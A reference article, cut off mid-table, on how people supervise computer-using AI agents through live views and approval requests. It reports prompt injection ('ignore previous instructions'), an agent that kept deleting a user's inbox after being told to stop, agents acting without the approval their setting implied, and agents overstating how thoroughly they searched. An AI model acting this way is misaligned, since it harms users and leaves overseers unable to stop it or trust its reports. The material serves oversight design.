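# Supervision interfaces for computer-using AI agents: what a person needs to see to let an agent continue or to step in

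## How a computer-using agent works and what its supervisor has to decide

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading a screen or web page and clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. A user asks in ordinary language for a result, such as a booked flight or a renewed permit, and the agent works through websites and programs until it produces the result or gives up. These agents are useful because they can work with the many websites that offer no API (a structured channel through which one program sends requests to another).

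The supervisor is the person who remains responsible for what the agent does and can let it continue, correct it, take over from it or stop it. This may be the user or an operator appointed by an organisation. Researchers and product designers disagree on whether the supervisor should see the live screen, requests for approval before risky actions, the agent's plan, the finished result checked against the user's requirements, or only the cases that monitoring software picks out. It helps to know what information the agent works from before comparing these options, because most of that information is of little use to a person deciding whether to let the agent continue.

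### The products in late 2026

OpenAI builds computer use into ChatGPT. Its *Using your computer and browser* lists three plugins: Computer operates desktop programs, Browser works inside the ChatGPT desktop app, and Chrome works in the user's regular browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company's own browser, Atlas, stopped working on 9 August 2026, and its agent functions moved into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

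Anthropic offers developers two sets of tools for its Claude models, one for web pages (*Browser use tool*) and one for a whole desktop (*Computer use tool*). Google's equivalent for its Gemini models, *Computer use*, covers browsers, phones and desktops. Google also has a consumer feature in Chrome called auto browse, according to the Czech technology publication SMARTmania (*ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči* (2026)). With both companies' developer tools, the developer's own application executes every action, so the developer, not the model's maker, largely decides what a supervisor sees.

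### The agent's cycle

All these systems run the same loop, which Microsoft abbreviates to screenshot, action, screenshot. Google illustrates it with a request to find a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii. The application sends the model the request and a screenshot of the current screen. The model returns one proposed action, a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a short note of intent: "Click the search box to type the destination." The coordinates refer to a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so on a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels the application clicks 648 pixels from the left edge and 108 from the top. It then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop repeats until the model determines that the task is complete or something else ends the run.

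Many agents no longer act one click at a time, so a "step" that a supervisor might inspect can be anything from a single mouse click to a page of code. Claude can return several actions in a single turn, for example a click on a search field, the text to type and a request for a fresh screenshot. Because one turn may complete a procedure of several steps, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to place the check before each action. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that the model operate the interface by writing short programs, which can contain loops and conditions.

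In the last step of the cycle, the agent looks at the screen again, but this check is not always reliable. Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, so Anthropic suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and judge whether the step succeeded. Even then, the screenshot may not show whether it did. AI Engineer's guide *Computer Use* points out that a form field can display a new value before the website has saved it. A screenshot can therefore look the same whether or not the value has been saved.

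*Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the agent's loop as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t the agent selects an action aₜ, given its internal state hₜ, its current observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The survey stresses that oₜ is always partial. Relevant facts may lie outside the window, arrive late or be out of date, and a permission prompt may appear after the agent has settled on a plan. A supervisor usually has even less information, because they see only part of what the agent observed. The screen also doesn't contain g and c, which are in the user's request and in the user's head, and the user never put much of c into words.

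An agent's pace also matters to its supervisor. AI Engineer cites measurements that Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang made in June 2025 of Agent S2 on 37 desktop tasks. Planning and reflection took roughly 75 to 94 per cent of the elapsed time, depending on the kind of application. These figures come from one older configuration, and newer models will differ. They suggest that a person watching such an agent may see a motionless screen for most of the run, then a short burst of input.

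### What the agent reads

Besides screenshots, an agent can work from the structure of the page, which a browser holds in two forms. The document object model, or DOM, represents the page as nested elements, such as a form containing its fields or a table containing its rows. The accessibility tree is a simpler description that the browser provides for assistive software such as screen readers. It gives each element's role (button, link, checkbox), name, value and state, such as whether a checkbox is ticked. The tree omits some elements of the DOM, and either can differ from what a person sees on the screen. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) explains that agents use the tree because it avoids both the clutter of raw page code and the cost of processing images.

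In Anthropic's format, a line of the tree reads `button "Search" [ref_4]`, and the agent clicks the button by naming `ref_4`. Anthropic prefers references to coordinates wherever the page has a usable tree, because a reference still points to the same button after the layout shifts. If an advertisement loads and pushes the page down by 80 pixels, coordinates that were correct now point to something else. The agent still needs coordinates where the tree has gaps, such as in drawings, embedded video or remote desktops.

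The agent needs this information to hit the intended control, but it is of little use to the supervisor. The entry "click at 648, 108" is meaningless to them without the picture that went with it, and an element's name helps only a little more. Playwright, a widely used library for automating browsers, documents a click on element `e12`, a button called "Submit". The supervisor would want to know what the agent is submitting, to whom, and whether anyone can take it back. AI Engineer describes a table in which two projects, Cedar and Maple, each have a button called "Edit". Only the row distinguishes the two buttons, so the entry "clicked Edit" doesn't show whether the agent chose the right project.

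Chen and colleagues observe that a small icon or checkbox can have much larger consequences than its appearance suggests, and that a click, which means little in itself, is high-risk when it confirms a deletion. Google's note of intent improves on coordinates because a person can read it, but it explains only why the agent wants to click, and the click may have other effects.

### The parking permit

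Suppose an agent is using a city website for the first time to carry out a user's request: "renew my parking permit for one year". The agent has entered the number plate, selected the one-year permit and reached an order summary with a "Continue" button, which it is about to click. Below the visible part of the page (the viewport), a pre-ticked checkbox turns on automatic yearly renewal.

A screenshot of the viewport does not include the box. The page structure may not include it either, because Anthropic's page-reading tool returns only visible elements by default, and the agent must request a fuller reading to get those outside the viewport. The agent may therefore have no information about the box. Or it may have read the whole page, found a ticked checkbox among forty other elements, and treated it as the site's normal setting. The two cases look the same to a supervisor. In both, the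 agent clicks the right button, the next page loads, and a note of intent such as "click Continue to proceed to payment" would be true.

The box is an example of deceptive design, also known as a dark pattern, which is a page layout that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Companies developed these layouts to influence human customers, and they work, so a supervisor looking at the same page may be steered too. This is a concern for anyone who relies on the supervisor as the safeguard.

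Prompt injection, a different hazard from deceptive design, is text on a page or in a file that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a page telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and go to another address, and acknowledges that Claude sometimes obeys such text. The company trains the model to resist it and also runs classifiers, programs that scan what the browser returns and prompt the model to check whether a suspicious instruction came from the user. A supervisor who reads the injected sentence would usually see that the user never wrote it, whereas with deceptive design the supervisor can have the whole page in view and still miss the box.

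Giving the agent more kinds of input only partly helps. AI Engineer describes a demonstration in which the word marking a deceptive button as an advertisement was part of an image, so it was missing from the page structure given to the agent. Screenshots included the word but could miss anything outside the viewport.

### The supervisor's options

At the permit page the supervisor has five options, and they need different information for each.

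| Option | What the supervisor does | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Lets the agent click the button | That the click buys one year and nothing else |
| Answer a question | Tells the agent whether they want automatic renewal | What each answer commits them to |
| Correct | Tells the agent to clear the box first | That the box exists and has a tick in it |
| Take over | Clears the box in the agent's browser, then hands the browser back | Where the box is and what the agent has already entered |
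| Stop | Ends the run | What the agent has already submitted |

Answering the agent's question is the easiest of these for the supervisor, but it depends on the agent noticing that there is something to ask. Stopping the agent seems the safest, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has already paid for a permit, possibly with renewal switched on, the supervisor who stops it has to sort out any problems without its help.

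Current products support these options unevenly. In a booking demonstration that OpenAI provides for developers, the agent asks for approval before it submits a reservation, and the user can watch the browser, take control, return control or stop. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT agent pauses at every login so that the user can operate the virtual browser directly, which keeps passwords out of the chat. Google attaches a safety decision to proposed actions, which determines whether the application executes them, asks the user first or refuses. A user can also reserve a decision in advance by telling the agent where to stop. One of OpenAI's sample requests for the Chrome extension, cited in NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026), asks ChatGPT to fill in a registration form and "stop before submitting". In the permit case, that instruction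 would make the agent pause at the right place, but the box would still be out of sight.

### Supervisory control and situation awareness

Engineers worked with this division of labour long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied people who directed remote manipulators and automated plants, and called the arrangement supervisory control. In his account, a computer senses and acts from moment to moment, while a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. Most of the argument over computer-using agents concerns how the supervisor moves from monitoring to intervening.

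The older work carries over with one large reservation. A control-room operator has instruments designed for the job and has trained on how the plant behaves. The supervisor of a computer-using agent has only the city's permit page, and the procedure is new each time. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes systems that execute a policy fixed beforehand by a developer from agents that generate a course of action at runtime, from a goal and whatever they find. Nobody can have reviewed the agent's route through the city website in advance, because the agent worked it out as it went. Foster concludes that the central problem of oversight shifts from issuing commands to allocating attention.

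Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which grew out of research on pilots, describes what attention has to achieve. It distinguishes three levels: a person perceives the relevant elements of a situation, understands what they mean together in light of the goal, and predicts what will happen next. Each level builds on the one before, so a person who has missed an element will generally misunderstand the situation and wrongly predict what will happen next, often with complete confidence.

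For someone supervising an agent, the levels correspond fairly well to progress, intent and risk. The supervisor perceives progress: which page the agent has reached, what it has entered and what the page now contains. Understanding intent means grasping what the agent is trying to do and comparing that with what the user wanted. Projecting risk means foreseeing what the next action will change in the world and whether anyone can change it back. In the permit case, the failure is one of perception, but scrolling down to the box would fix only that. The supervisor would still have to see that a yearly renewal conflicts with a request for one year, and foresee a charge twelve months away that nothing on the page draws attention to.

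### When a check is worth its cost

Attention costs something, so the supervisor needs some idea of when to spend it. The rule that follows is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, d the chance that checking reveals the error, and C the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the supervisor pays C for certain and still bears the loss when the error slips through, which adds p × L × (1 − d). Checking is therefore the cheaper course when

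p × L × d > C.

Suppose that 2 in every 100 clicks like the one on "Continue" are wrong (p = 0.02) and that an unwanted renewal would cost the user $400 before they noticed it. A check has an even chance of exposing the box (d = 0.5) and takes a minute of the supervisor's time, worth $1. Checking this click averts an expected loss of 0.02 × $400 × 0.5 = $4, which exceeds $1, so the supervisor should check it. If the whole renewal takes 40 actions and only this one can cause the loss, checking all of them costs $40 to avert the same $4, so it is better not to check actions such as scrolling and filling in the number plate.

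The value of the check also depends on what the supervisor sees. If the display shows only the words "The agent wants to click Continue", the chance d of discovering the box might be 0.05. The check is then worth 40 cents and still costs a dollar, so a supervisor who approves the request without checking has calculated correctly, and the problem is the display. If the box appears next to the button, d might rise to 0.9 and the value of the check to $7.20. With the other numbers unchanged, the check breaks even at d = 0.125.

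A display is therefore worth having only if it can change p, L or d while there is still time to act. It can lower p by exposing a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, or revise the supervisor's estimate of p by supplying evidence about this particular click. It can reduce L by prompting the supervisor to step in before the damage grows, or by offering a way to undo the action. It can raise d by showing the decisive fact. Making the check quicker helps by lowering C, but if d is zero, the left side is also zero and no check is worth making, however quick it is.

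The rule ignores what is lost when a person stops an agent that was right. It also treats every check as independent, although a person's fortieth check of the afternoon is unlikely to be as good as the first. Supervisors also don't know p or d precisely. The rule is least reliable when the possible loss is large, because a modest error in p is then enough to change the answer. For such cases, an earlier edition of Google's *Computer Use*, from the tool's preview period, recommended close supervision of important tasks and advised against using the agent at all where nobody could correct a serious error.

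How long the supervisor has to step in depends on whether the action can be undone. If the city lets users turn off renewal from their account page, a supervisor who sees on the receipt that renewal is on can still prevent next year's charge. If the city won't refund a payment, the supervisor has to step in before the agent clicks to pay.

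## Showing the supervisor the live screen

The most direct way to help a supervisor step in before an agent clicks is to show them a live view, which is a real-time copy of the agent's screen. It needs no cooperation from the website, so the supervisor can see any page the agent can open.

A live view also lets a supervisor see what the agent does without relying on the agent's own account. An agent comparing holiday rentals may look at only the first few and then report that it has found the best one. The report would read the same if the agent had looked at all of them, but a person watching would see that it hadn't. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who said that, by watching the agent scroll, they would know it had considered only six rentals.

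People already know how to read a screen, so a supervisor needs no training to see that a shopping cart holds two items instead of one. Unlike a plan or a list of approval requests, a live screen also lets the supervisor operate the agent's browser. When a site asks for a password, a code from the user's phone or a card number, the supervisor can type it in themselves, so the agent never has to handle it.

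### How live view, watch mode and takeover work

Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* describes a live screen for developers. Live View shows the page, its DOM, its console (the browser's log of errors and messages) and its network requests for any browser session in progress. A person who opens the session's Live View address can operate the page, solve the problem and hand control back to the script. At launch, the person had to notice that the agent was stuck, but Cloudflare said it would next add a way for the agent to signal this. Developers can also replay a recording of a session after it has ended.

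In January 2025, OpenAI introduced Operator, a browser agent for consumers. According to *Introducing Operator*, the agent asked the user to take over when a site needed login or payment details. On particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, it required the user to supervise it closely, which OpenAI called watch mode.

Later products enforced watch mode by checking for signs that the user was present. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator, paused when the user became inactive. In the Atlas browser, the agent paused on sensitive sites if the user left its tab, according to an OpenAI statement that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reposted. These checks can show that the page is in front of the user, but not that the user is reading it.

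OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes what happened when the user took over at a login page. The system took no screenshots until the user returned control. The agent then tried to continue from where it had stopped, but sometimes it had to re-establish the run or ask again. Because it had no screenshots from the takeover, the agent had to infer anything the user did beyond signing in, such as changing a travel date, from the page it got back. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted any change of control to be obvious, and one suggested dimming the screen to mark it.

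OpenAI has since withdrawn Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, so these accounts of watch mode are now history. Live views remain in several current products:

- In the ChatGPT desktop app, the user and ChatGPT see the same page, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.
- In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, a browser opens in a panel beside the task, and Claude clicks and types in it "while you watch". The user can also steer the task from a phone, provided the desktop app stays open.
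- ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's replacement for ChatGPT agent, uses a separate cloud browser, which the user can watch live according to Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*.

For the cloud browser, however, OpenAI directs the user's attention mainly to the conversation. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to approve access to the website, sign in through a secure form, follow progress in the conversation and review any requests for confirmation. An earlier version of the page ruled out signing in, and tasks that needed it stopped. Takeover still fails at times. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes cases in which the browser prompted the reviewer to take over but he couldn't because the interface had frozen.

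### What the screen leaves out

A live view shows one part of one page at a time. A supervisor would not see the pre-ticked renewal box in the parking permit example, or most of a long set of terms and conditions, unless the agent scrolled down to them. ChatGPT's desktop browser can work across several tabs, so a supervisor looking at one tab may not see what the agent found in another.

The live screen also doesn't show whether the website has saved what a form displays. The network requests contain the evidence that the site received an entry. Cloudflare's Live View makes these available, but few people outside software development could interpret them. It is just as hard to tell from the screen what a button will do. "Continue" may open the next page, or it may accept a contract and start a subscription, depending on code that runs after the click.

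Once the agent makes a choice, the screen no longer shows the alternatives. If it picks one of eight hotels, the next page shows that hotel but not the other seven. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to know which other path had been open, to judge how far back to send the agent after a mistake. Another imagined a tree of all the options with the agent's route marked, where the user could choose a different branch.

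A supervisor also can't tell from the page on screen how much of the task is done. An order form may be the last step or the first of three bookings. Participants asked to see the agent's progress, the expected duration and confirmation that each step had worked, particularly for times when they weren't watching.

### When people want to watch

Cheng and colleagues collected these wishes in a Wizard-of-Oz study. Their 20 participants, all from one large technology company, typed requests to what they believed was a browser agent, but a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. Participants could see the page beside the chat and had a button to interrupt the agent. Each did six tasks on either a holiday rental site or a shopping site. In one task the agent got stuck in a loop, in another it chose the wrong option, and two others involved spending money and contacting another person.

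Participants wanted the agent's actions to be visible at all times, but most didn't expect to follow them closely in real life. One remarked that an agent would save little time or energy if they had to watch it closely. Participants preferred to do their own work when the risk was low, when they had given the agent a specific goal, or when they already trusted it.

They wanted to watch closely when a task had serious consequences, such as an irreversible purchase, or when the user's request had left a choice open. They also wanted to watch closely on unfamiliar websites, even when little was at stake. For example, a participant who had never registered a bus card said they would want the agent to go step by step. The participants had no interest in being told that the agent was clicking the only button on the page.

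These preferences are sensible, but people can act on them only if they know when such a moment has arrived. A user would see nothing on the permit page to indicate that this click needed attention. Many participants used the interrupt button when they saw the agent make a mistake or repeat steps without making progress, yet one called it "definitely not enough" for a user who isn't watching the screen. The participants were also familiar with the technology, and the study recorded what they said they wanted when a researcher asked, not what they would notice in everyday use.

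An agent's slow pace makes it even harder to keep watching, because the supervisor is tempted to look away when the screen stays still for long stretches. Futurism quotes an early Operator user who found it "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to.

The cost of watching grows with the length of the run. In the permit example, a 2 per cent chance of losing $400 is an expected loss of $8. If the supervisor's time is worth $1 a minute, watching for more than eight minutes costs more than the expected loss, even if they are certain to catch the error. When OpenAI launched Atlas, the software developer Simon Willison objected that the security and privacy risks of browser agents still seemed insurmountably high to him. As far as he could tell, the main defence against prompt injection was to expect the user to watch the agent carefully at all times.

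### People supervising an agent on deceptive pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do when they are watching an agent. They built 16 websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video services, each with a different deceptive design and an ordinary task, such as buying a product or posting a comment.

Six agents first attempted the tasks alone. Four were general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that controlled a browser through the Browser Use framework. The other two, Operator and Claude's computer-use agent, were commercial products designed for this kind of work. All four general models left a pre-selected checkbox checked. Two of them had noticed the box, and one reasoned that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". Both commercial agents stopped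 to ask the user.

Operator performed best, avoiding 11 of the 16 deceptive designs and stopping to ask at the other five. Claude's agent avoided ten, asked at four and fell for two. However, the agents rarely recognised the designs they avoided. No agent identified the deceptive design in its stated reasoning on more than six of the 16 sites, and some avoided it just by taking the first acceptable option.

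Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people, with an average age of about 31, and didn't tell them that the study concerned deceptive design. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, in varying order. When supervising, they watched recordings of Operator at work, with its text on one side and the page on the other. They could pause the video, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement. This minimal watch mode didn't let them correct the agent or take over.

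The table gives the share of people who avoided each design, beside Operator's own result. Each percentage rests on about eleven people.

| Deceptive design | Operator alone | Person alone | Person supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected setting | Asked | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusing question | Asked | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Asked | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | Asked | 20.0% | 33.3% |
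| Optional registration that looks compulsory | Asked | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Bait and switch | Avoided | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Details withheld until late, such as an extra item in the cart | Avoided | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Layout that favours one option | Avoided | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Emotional language or images | Avoided | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Repeated interruptions | Avoided | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Claims of scarcity or popularity | Avoided | 90.9% | 100.0% |
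| Misleading claims about what others do | Avoided | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Unnecessary extra steps | Avoided | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Too many options | Avoided | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| False time pressure | Avoided | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Shaming | Avoided | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In Tang and colleagues' figures, people supervising the agent avoided ten of the 16 designs more often than people working alone, and two less often. Both groups avoided the other four every time. They write, a little more favourably, that people were less likely to fall for the design in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. The simple average avoidance rate over all 16 was 72 per cent for people alone and 85 per cent for supervisors.

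This improvement isn't all due to the live view. Operator had avoided 11 of the designs without help, so if the recordings showed the same behaviour, the supervisor only had to let it continue. The five designs at which Operator had stopped to ask are a better test of the supervisor. Supervisors avoided these 54 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent for people working alone. That is a worthwhile gain, but supervisors still fell for these designs nearly half the time.

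Some of the gain came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided the trap without noticing it. They lost little by stopping because their personal details were fictional and they had nothing to buy, whereas a real user would still need to finish the shopping.

Supervisors also reported noticing deceptive design less often. Participants said they had noticed none after 66 per cent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent of the tasks they did alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, a narrowing of attention to the path the agent has chosen. Four participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." The difference of seven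 percentage points is small, and part of it may arise because an agent that avoids a deceptive design gives the supervisor less chance to see it.

The display was tiring to use. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's text and the page, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent acted as it did, and one assumed, without being sure, that it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues propose putting the explanation on the page itself, with highlights marking what the agent has read and which options it considered, so that the supervisor has only one place to look. But if the highlights come from the agent, the live view loses some of the independence that makes it attractive.

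Operator is no longer available, and newer agents may handle these pages differently. Real sites also combine several deceptive designs, whereas each test site had one. The study's findings about people's attention are likely to remain valid longer than its scores for particular agents.

### Why a misleading page also misleads the supervisor

Deceptive pages influence what people notice and take for granted. A live view shows the supervisor the same bright button and small print that any other visitor would see, and the supervisor reads them with the same habits. Several of Tang and colleagues' participants scanned pages for anything that "jumps out", which doesn't help in finding information deliberately made inconspicuous. Others accepted an unnecessary registration because they were used to sites that require one.

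The argument for having a supervisor is weaker when the same features of a page mislead both the supervisor and the agent. Suppose each misses half of all traps. If their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the traps get past both. If their mistakes have the same causes, as many as half can get past both, in which case the supervisor catches nothing that the agent missed.

People do better when they can compare the page with something they know from elsewhere. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70 per cent of those working alone noticed and removed it, because they knew they wanted only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also spotted the duplicate but went on to the checkout anyway. A supervisor watching that agent could have prevented the mistake, because the extra item on the screen plainly contradicted the request. The registration page didn't contradict the request to post a comment,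 which doesn't specify whether posting requires an account, so the supervisor had only the page to go by.

People also looked more closely when the agent stopped. While the recording ran, most participants accepted what Operator did unless something seemed odd. When it asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always examined the action first. The pauses may therefore have helped participants supervise the agent as much as seeing the screen did.

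## Asking for approval before risky actions

An approval request pauses the agent before a risky action until a person accepts or rejects the action.

The case for this arrangement is that very few actions matter. If the software requests approval only for the one click in the permit renewal that could cause a loss, the supervisor can ignore the other 39 and do something else. Inattention is also less dangerous than with a live view, because the agent waits for an answer instead of carrying on. No payment, message or deletion goes ahead without someone's consent.

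The pause for approval has to be built into the software, because an agent may disregard an instruction to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

*ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on live websites and shows that software can enforce a pause before an irreversible action. For each task, people identify the final message from browser to server that would have an irreversible effect, and the test software blocks it whatever the agent clicks. But this works only because somebody has studied the task beforehand, and the benchmark leaves out tasks that blocking one message can't make safe. Nobody has studied the city's permit page this way, so the software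 has to identify the risky click itself.

### How a system decides that a click is risky

The simplest method is a fixed list of actions that always need approval, such as paying, sending, deleting and entering a password. Yan's study used four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), which presents a set of test cases for judging web actions, includes a broader category covering unauthorised payments, subscriptions, record changes and grants of access. People can understand these lists, and the system behaves predictably as long as it can tell which category a click belongs to. That is easy for a button marked "Pay" but hard for one marked "Continue". The categories are also coarse. In Yan's study, "spending money" covered both an airport ride that the user had requested and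 a lounge pass that they hadn't.

Another method is to let the agent's model decide when to ask. Because the model has read the instruction and the page, it can respond to situations that no list covers, as Operator did when it stopped at five of Tang and colleagues' deceptive designs. The drawback is that the model still decides whether to ask when it has misunderstood the page.

Users may not know which approval method an agent is using. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but the setting seemed to mean that Claude would ask first. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found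 no way to approve anything in advance. They found no permission settings for the remote browser in ChatGPT's former agent mode.

A third method is to train a separate classifier on examples. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,939 actions from 193 real websites for this purpose. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that changed something, and carried one out only when they couldn't otherwise judge its consequences. They assigned each action to one of three risk levels.

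| Risk level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Trivial effects that the user can undo immediately | Typing a review without submitting it, following a link |
| Low | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Logging out, adding an item to a cart |
| High | Significant or irreversible effects, including effects on other people and legal, financial or ethical risks | Posting a review, sending an email, booking a test drive, deleting an account |

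Zheng and colleagues then gave several models a screenshot with the proposed action marked on it. The next table shows the share of high-risk actions that each model recognised as high-risk.

| Test websites | GPT-4o | o3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on WebGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-visited sites | 24.0% | 31.2% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| Social media and entertainment, absent from the training data | 39.0% | 38.7% | 22.3% | 66.8% |
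| New sites of a familiar kind | 47.5% | 50.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Sites that appear in the training data | 42.0% | 41.4% | 20.2% | 83.2% |

These models are now old, so their scores don't show what current ones can do. Training had a striking effect, though, enabling a small model to outperform much larger ones. The trained model still missed a third of the high-risk actions on unfamiliar kinds of site. Zheng and colleagues consider even one miss in twenty intolerable where money or legal commitments are involved.

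The models also raised false alarms. They often rated the middle steps of a US passport application as high risk, although nothing happens until the applicant clicks "Submit". They did the same with a "Checkout" button that didn't necessarily place an order. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If 39 of the 40 actions in the permit renewal are harmless and a classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, the supervisor receives about two needless requests for every one that matters.

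*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) looked at whether catching individual actions makes whole tasks safer. It tested guardrails on desktop programs. A guardrail is a model that judges each action before the agent performs it. Each one received the user's instruction, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the proposed action, and labelled the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best guardrail labelled 79.9 per cent of 324 actions correctly.

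The researchers then added hazards, such as extra files and protected settings, to 45 desktop tasks. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. The best guardrail, which had judged four in five isolated actions correctly, reduced unsafe completions only from 17 to 15 and didn't change the number of safe ones.

A guardrail can improve on this by predicting what an action will do before rating it. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that works this way and detects long-term risks better than guardrails that judge only the current action. However, open-weight models used without special training for the prediction often wrongly rated reasonable exploration as high risk.

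In the permit example, rating the button correctly would still not be enough. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) explains that a click can be a valid step in the task and still have an unauthorised consequence, because of an option already selected or a setting already saved. The ticked renewal box is one such setting. The paper's proposed system, Veer, compares the consequence with what the user authorised and changes the page before the agent acts. On the permit page, it would clear the box. However, Veer, like the agent, has to infer the state of the page from what the browser reveals.

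### What an approval request should contain

An approval request has to describe what the action will change, which depends on the values on the page as well as the button the agent clicks. It should list all the values that will take effect, including any the agent didn't set, such as a renewal box the site ticked. It should name the recipient and show the actual web address, because a password page may imitate a company it doesn't belong to. If the action involves money, the request should give the total, including today's charge and any later ones.

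The supervisor also needs to know whether they can undo the action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend this after interviewing and surveying software practitioners about the permissions they give coding agents. They point out that deleting something the user can easily restore is very different from making an irreversible change to a system. A request could show how to recover from the action, and the designer could reserve the strongest warnings for actions with no means of recovery.

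Next, the request should quote the words in the user's instruction that authorise the action. Permission to do something doesn't mean the user wants it done. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Looking for the authorising words also helps the system decide whether to ask at all. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* distinguishes actions that the user has neither authorised nor ruled out from those that are prohibited. If the user never mentioned automatic renewal, for example, the agent has reason to ask about it, but if the user has already said no, the agent should leave it off.

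The supervisor needs an option besides yes and no, because an action is often right except for one detail. In Zheng and colleagues' design, the user can approve the action, reject it so that the agent looks for a safer alternative, or revise it by changing it or performing it themselves.

People should also be able to specify how much a refusal rules out. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. A single "Deny" button doesn't distinguish between "Don't open this file" and "Don't use any method that needs my password."

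A poor request for the permit example would be:

> The agent wants to click "Continue". Allow or deny?

A good one, with invented details, might read:

> Continue to payment on the city's parking website?
>
> - Buying now: a one-year permit for plate KLM 482, $400.
> - Also on: automatic renewal, $400 every year. The site ticks this box by default.
> - Your request: "renew my parking permit for one year". It doesn't mention automatic renewal.
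> - Undoing this: the city gives no refunds, but you can turn off renewal in your account.
>
> Turn off renewal and continue / Continue with renewal on / Open the page / Stop

The longer request takes more time to read, but by the earlier calculation, seeing the box next to the button is well worth a minute of the supervisor's time.

The second line appears only if the software has read the form below the visible part of the page. If it hasn't, the supervisor sees a reassuring request that omits the one fact they need. The page can also change before the supervisor answers. Chen and colleagues warn that even a short delay between checking a page and acting on it can cause a failure. The software should therefore read the page again after the supervisor approves, and ask again if the price or any other value has changed.

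### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Even a good approval request doesn't help if the supervisor doesn't read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which runs commands on a developer's computer. Auto mode replaces most of its approval requests with a model that reviews commands and blocks those it judges dangerous.

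A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

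Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers rejected. The other figures in this table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
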